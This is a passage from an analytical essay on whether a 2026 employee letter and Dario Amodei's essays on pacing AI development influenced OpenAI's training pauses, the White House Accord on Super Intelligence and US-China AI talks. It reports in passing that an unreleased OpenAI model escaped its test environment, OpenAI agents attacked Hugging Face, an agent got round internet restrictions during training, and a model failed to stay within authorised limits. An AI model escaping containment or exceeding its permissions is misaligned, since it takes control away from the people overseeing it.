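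Speakers can also be more convincing when they argue against their own interests. In a 1966 experiment, the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found that a convicted criminal was more persuasive when he argued for giving courts more power than when he argued for giving them less. If the same applies to AI, Amodei's warnings should persuade readers who think a slowdown would hurt Anthropic and put off those who think it would help. Executives' warnings may also persuade people of more than the executives intended. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) pointed out that their talk of doom could lead voters to demand regulation.

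### OpenAI's pauses

On 18 August 2026, three weeks after AI company employees released *Pacing the Frontier*, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on models meant for release. The company's largest planned training run was also on hold.

OpenAI's stated reasons for the pause suggest a cause other than the letter, even though the dates fit. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, linked the pause to an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment. OpenAI, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, explained that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. It spent the pause securing its research environments and extending its monitoring, as one would expect after a security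 failure. OpenAI later said it restarted the large run on 28 August.

The pause was also not what the employees had requested, since they wanted tools for slowing every company together and OpenAI slowed down alone.

The Hugging Face attack probably contributed to both the pause and the letter's long list of signatures, so the two could have occurred together even if neither affected the other. People also misremember the order of events. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast recorded that September, the writer Jasmine Sun placed the letter at the end of July and the attack "shortly after that". The news had actually broken about a week before the letter, and thezvi was already discussing it the day after the release. Sun's order makes the letter look like a prediction of the attack, although the actual order suggests it was partly a reaction.

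Comparing OpenAI with another company would help if the two differed in only one respect. The PYMNTS headline suggests that Meta was speeding up that August, although some of its staff had signed too. But far more people had signed at OpenAI, and its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so we would expect OpenAI to slow down first whether the cause was the statement or the attack.

In September, OpenAI again paused training and other work in which its most capable models used tools. Press accounts of the trigger differ. The Press Trust of India traced the pause to an agent that got round internet restrictions during a training run on 20 September, while the Associated Press tied it to earlier incidents involving US government websites. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably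 stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Those tests would presumably have given the same results if nobody had signed a statement calling for restraint.

The letter could still have affected what the company did with the results. An OpenAI manager who proposed a pause in August could expect a more sympathetic hearing than in June, because so many of her colleagues had signed. This is plausible, but OpenAI's public explanations do not support it. Messages from the people who made the decision could support it, as could an earlier, similarly serious incident after which OpenAI had kept training.

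The letter's influence is clearer in the industry's vocabulary. Amodei, who had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, called his own essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. By October, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, Altman was taking his staff through three proposals the industry had discussed. So many people are unlikely to have chosen the same unusual verb by chance. A shared word does not slow anything down, but it does make a request easier to discuss than when every version of it was called a pause.

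### A promise made the same day

Altman's promise to admit embedded evaluators is much more likely to have been influenced by Amodei's essay. He made it on 12 September, the day the essay came out, and Outlook India said the promise directly mirrored the first step of Amodei's plan.

If OpenAI had been going to make the same promise anyway, on a random day in the next hundred, the chance of it falling on 12 September would have been 1%. Coincidence is therefore a poor explanation, though this does not rule out that the two companies had talked beforehand. METR had also just investigated the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI may already have been considering closer outside scrutiny. In that case the essay affected the date and wording of the promise more than the decision to make it. The essay's effect on conduct is less certain than its effect on the promise, since thezvi judged in December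 that neither company had delivered everything it had offered.

Musk and Demis Hassabis also endorsed the essay, but The New Indian Express observed that none of the endorsements named a rate of progress, so the endorsers gave up nothing by making them. The same column claims that in August the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceXAI each telephoned President Trump and stopped a plan for an industry self-regulator. If that is right, three private calls influenced policy that summer more than a letter from a thousand employees did, and Musk publicly backed Amodei a few weeks after making one of those calls.

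A few weeks is not long enough to judge an essay's effect on legislation. Even Anthropic's lobbyists were slower to respond than Altman. When the company's draft bill leaked in October, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the bill left out Amodei's proposals on pacing because they were "so new" that staff were still working out whether they could become policy language. His statement is reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

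### How governments responded

Some American lawmakers answered Amodei by name on the day his essay appeared. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) quotes Representative Ro Khanna, who wanted a ban on AI that improves itself and criminal penalties for developers. Representative Ted Lieu welcomed the evaluators but asked Amodei to certify that he could switch his models off. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who wanted OpenAI's newest model withdrawn, cited the security incidents rather than Amodei.

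These replies show that the essay got lawmakers' attention, but not that it changed anyone's position, and Khanna mainly criticised it. Sun pointed out on ChinaTalk that public anger over data centres was already building in August, so politicians had other reasons to take on the AI companies. The same caution applies to the second essay. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported that Representative Greg Casar responded to it by promoting a ban on superintelligence. But he and Senator Bernie Sanders already had a bill, and the essay gave them an occasion to advertise it.

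Trump rejected the request. The New Indian Express reported that within three days of the first essay, he had called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

On 29 September, however, he and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump prefers that term to "artificial intelligence".) The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding".

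Amodei later wrote that the accord recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord came 17 days after his essay, so he may have influenced it. But Anthropic was also a signatory, so any idea of his in the text could have come from a meeting rather than the essay. Recent incidents also gave the White House its own reasons to act, and a voluntary accord may have appealed to a president who wanted to avoid a law. The accord did not commit anyone to the slowdown that Amodei had asked for. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that in November Trump still opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology.

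The accord had a documented influence on a later proposal, at least as a justification. When OpenAI published its perplexity scores in November, Altman wrote in a post quoted by Zvi that the companies had agreed under the accord to establish safety standards. He thought discussing perplexity could further that goal.

China's government criticised Amodei's proposal. On 14 September, Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports that he called for "open and inclusive" development instead. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Alberto attributed that phrase to Xi Jinping, but *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story in the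 Los Angeles Times, attributes it to the newspaper. This matters because a president can negotiate much more freely if the hostile words came from a newspaper than if they were his own.

The Chinese government objected mainly to Amodei's wish to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also denied China computing power. But Chinese officials did not dismiss the risks, and the head of the Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage them.

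Less than two weeks after Guo's remarks, the United States and China agreed to hold talks about AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) opens by saying that the agreement came "after weeks of growing calls" for stricter regulation. The timing is right, but a reader can easily take "after" to mean "because of". Neither government credits Amodei or the employees in its description of the talks, which Washington called the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing called the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The White House referred to the "next exchange", which suggests that the two sides had already begun talking. The next meeting was due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

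When Trump and Xi met again in China in November, they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this. The idea also predated the 2026 statements, since Joe Biden and Xi had affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons in November 2024. The employees had asked for international work on the tools needed to pace AI, which went further than an exchange of views and an incident channel, and neither government had announced a project to build those tools.
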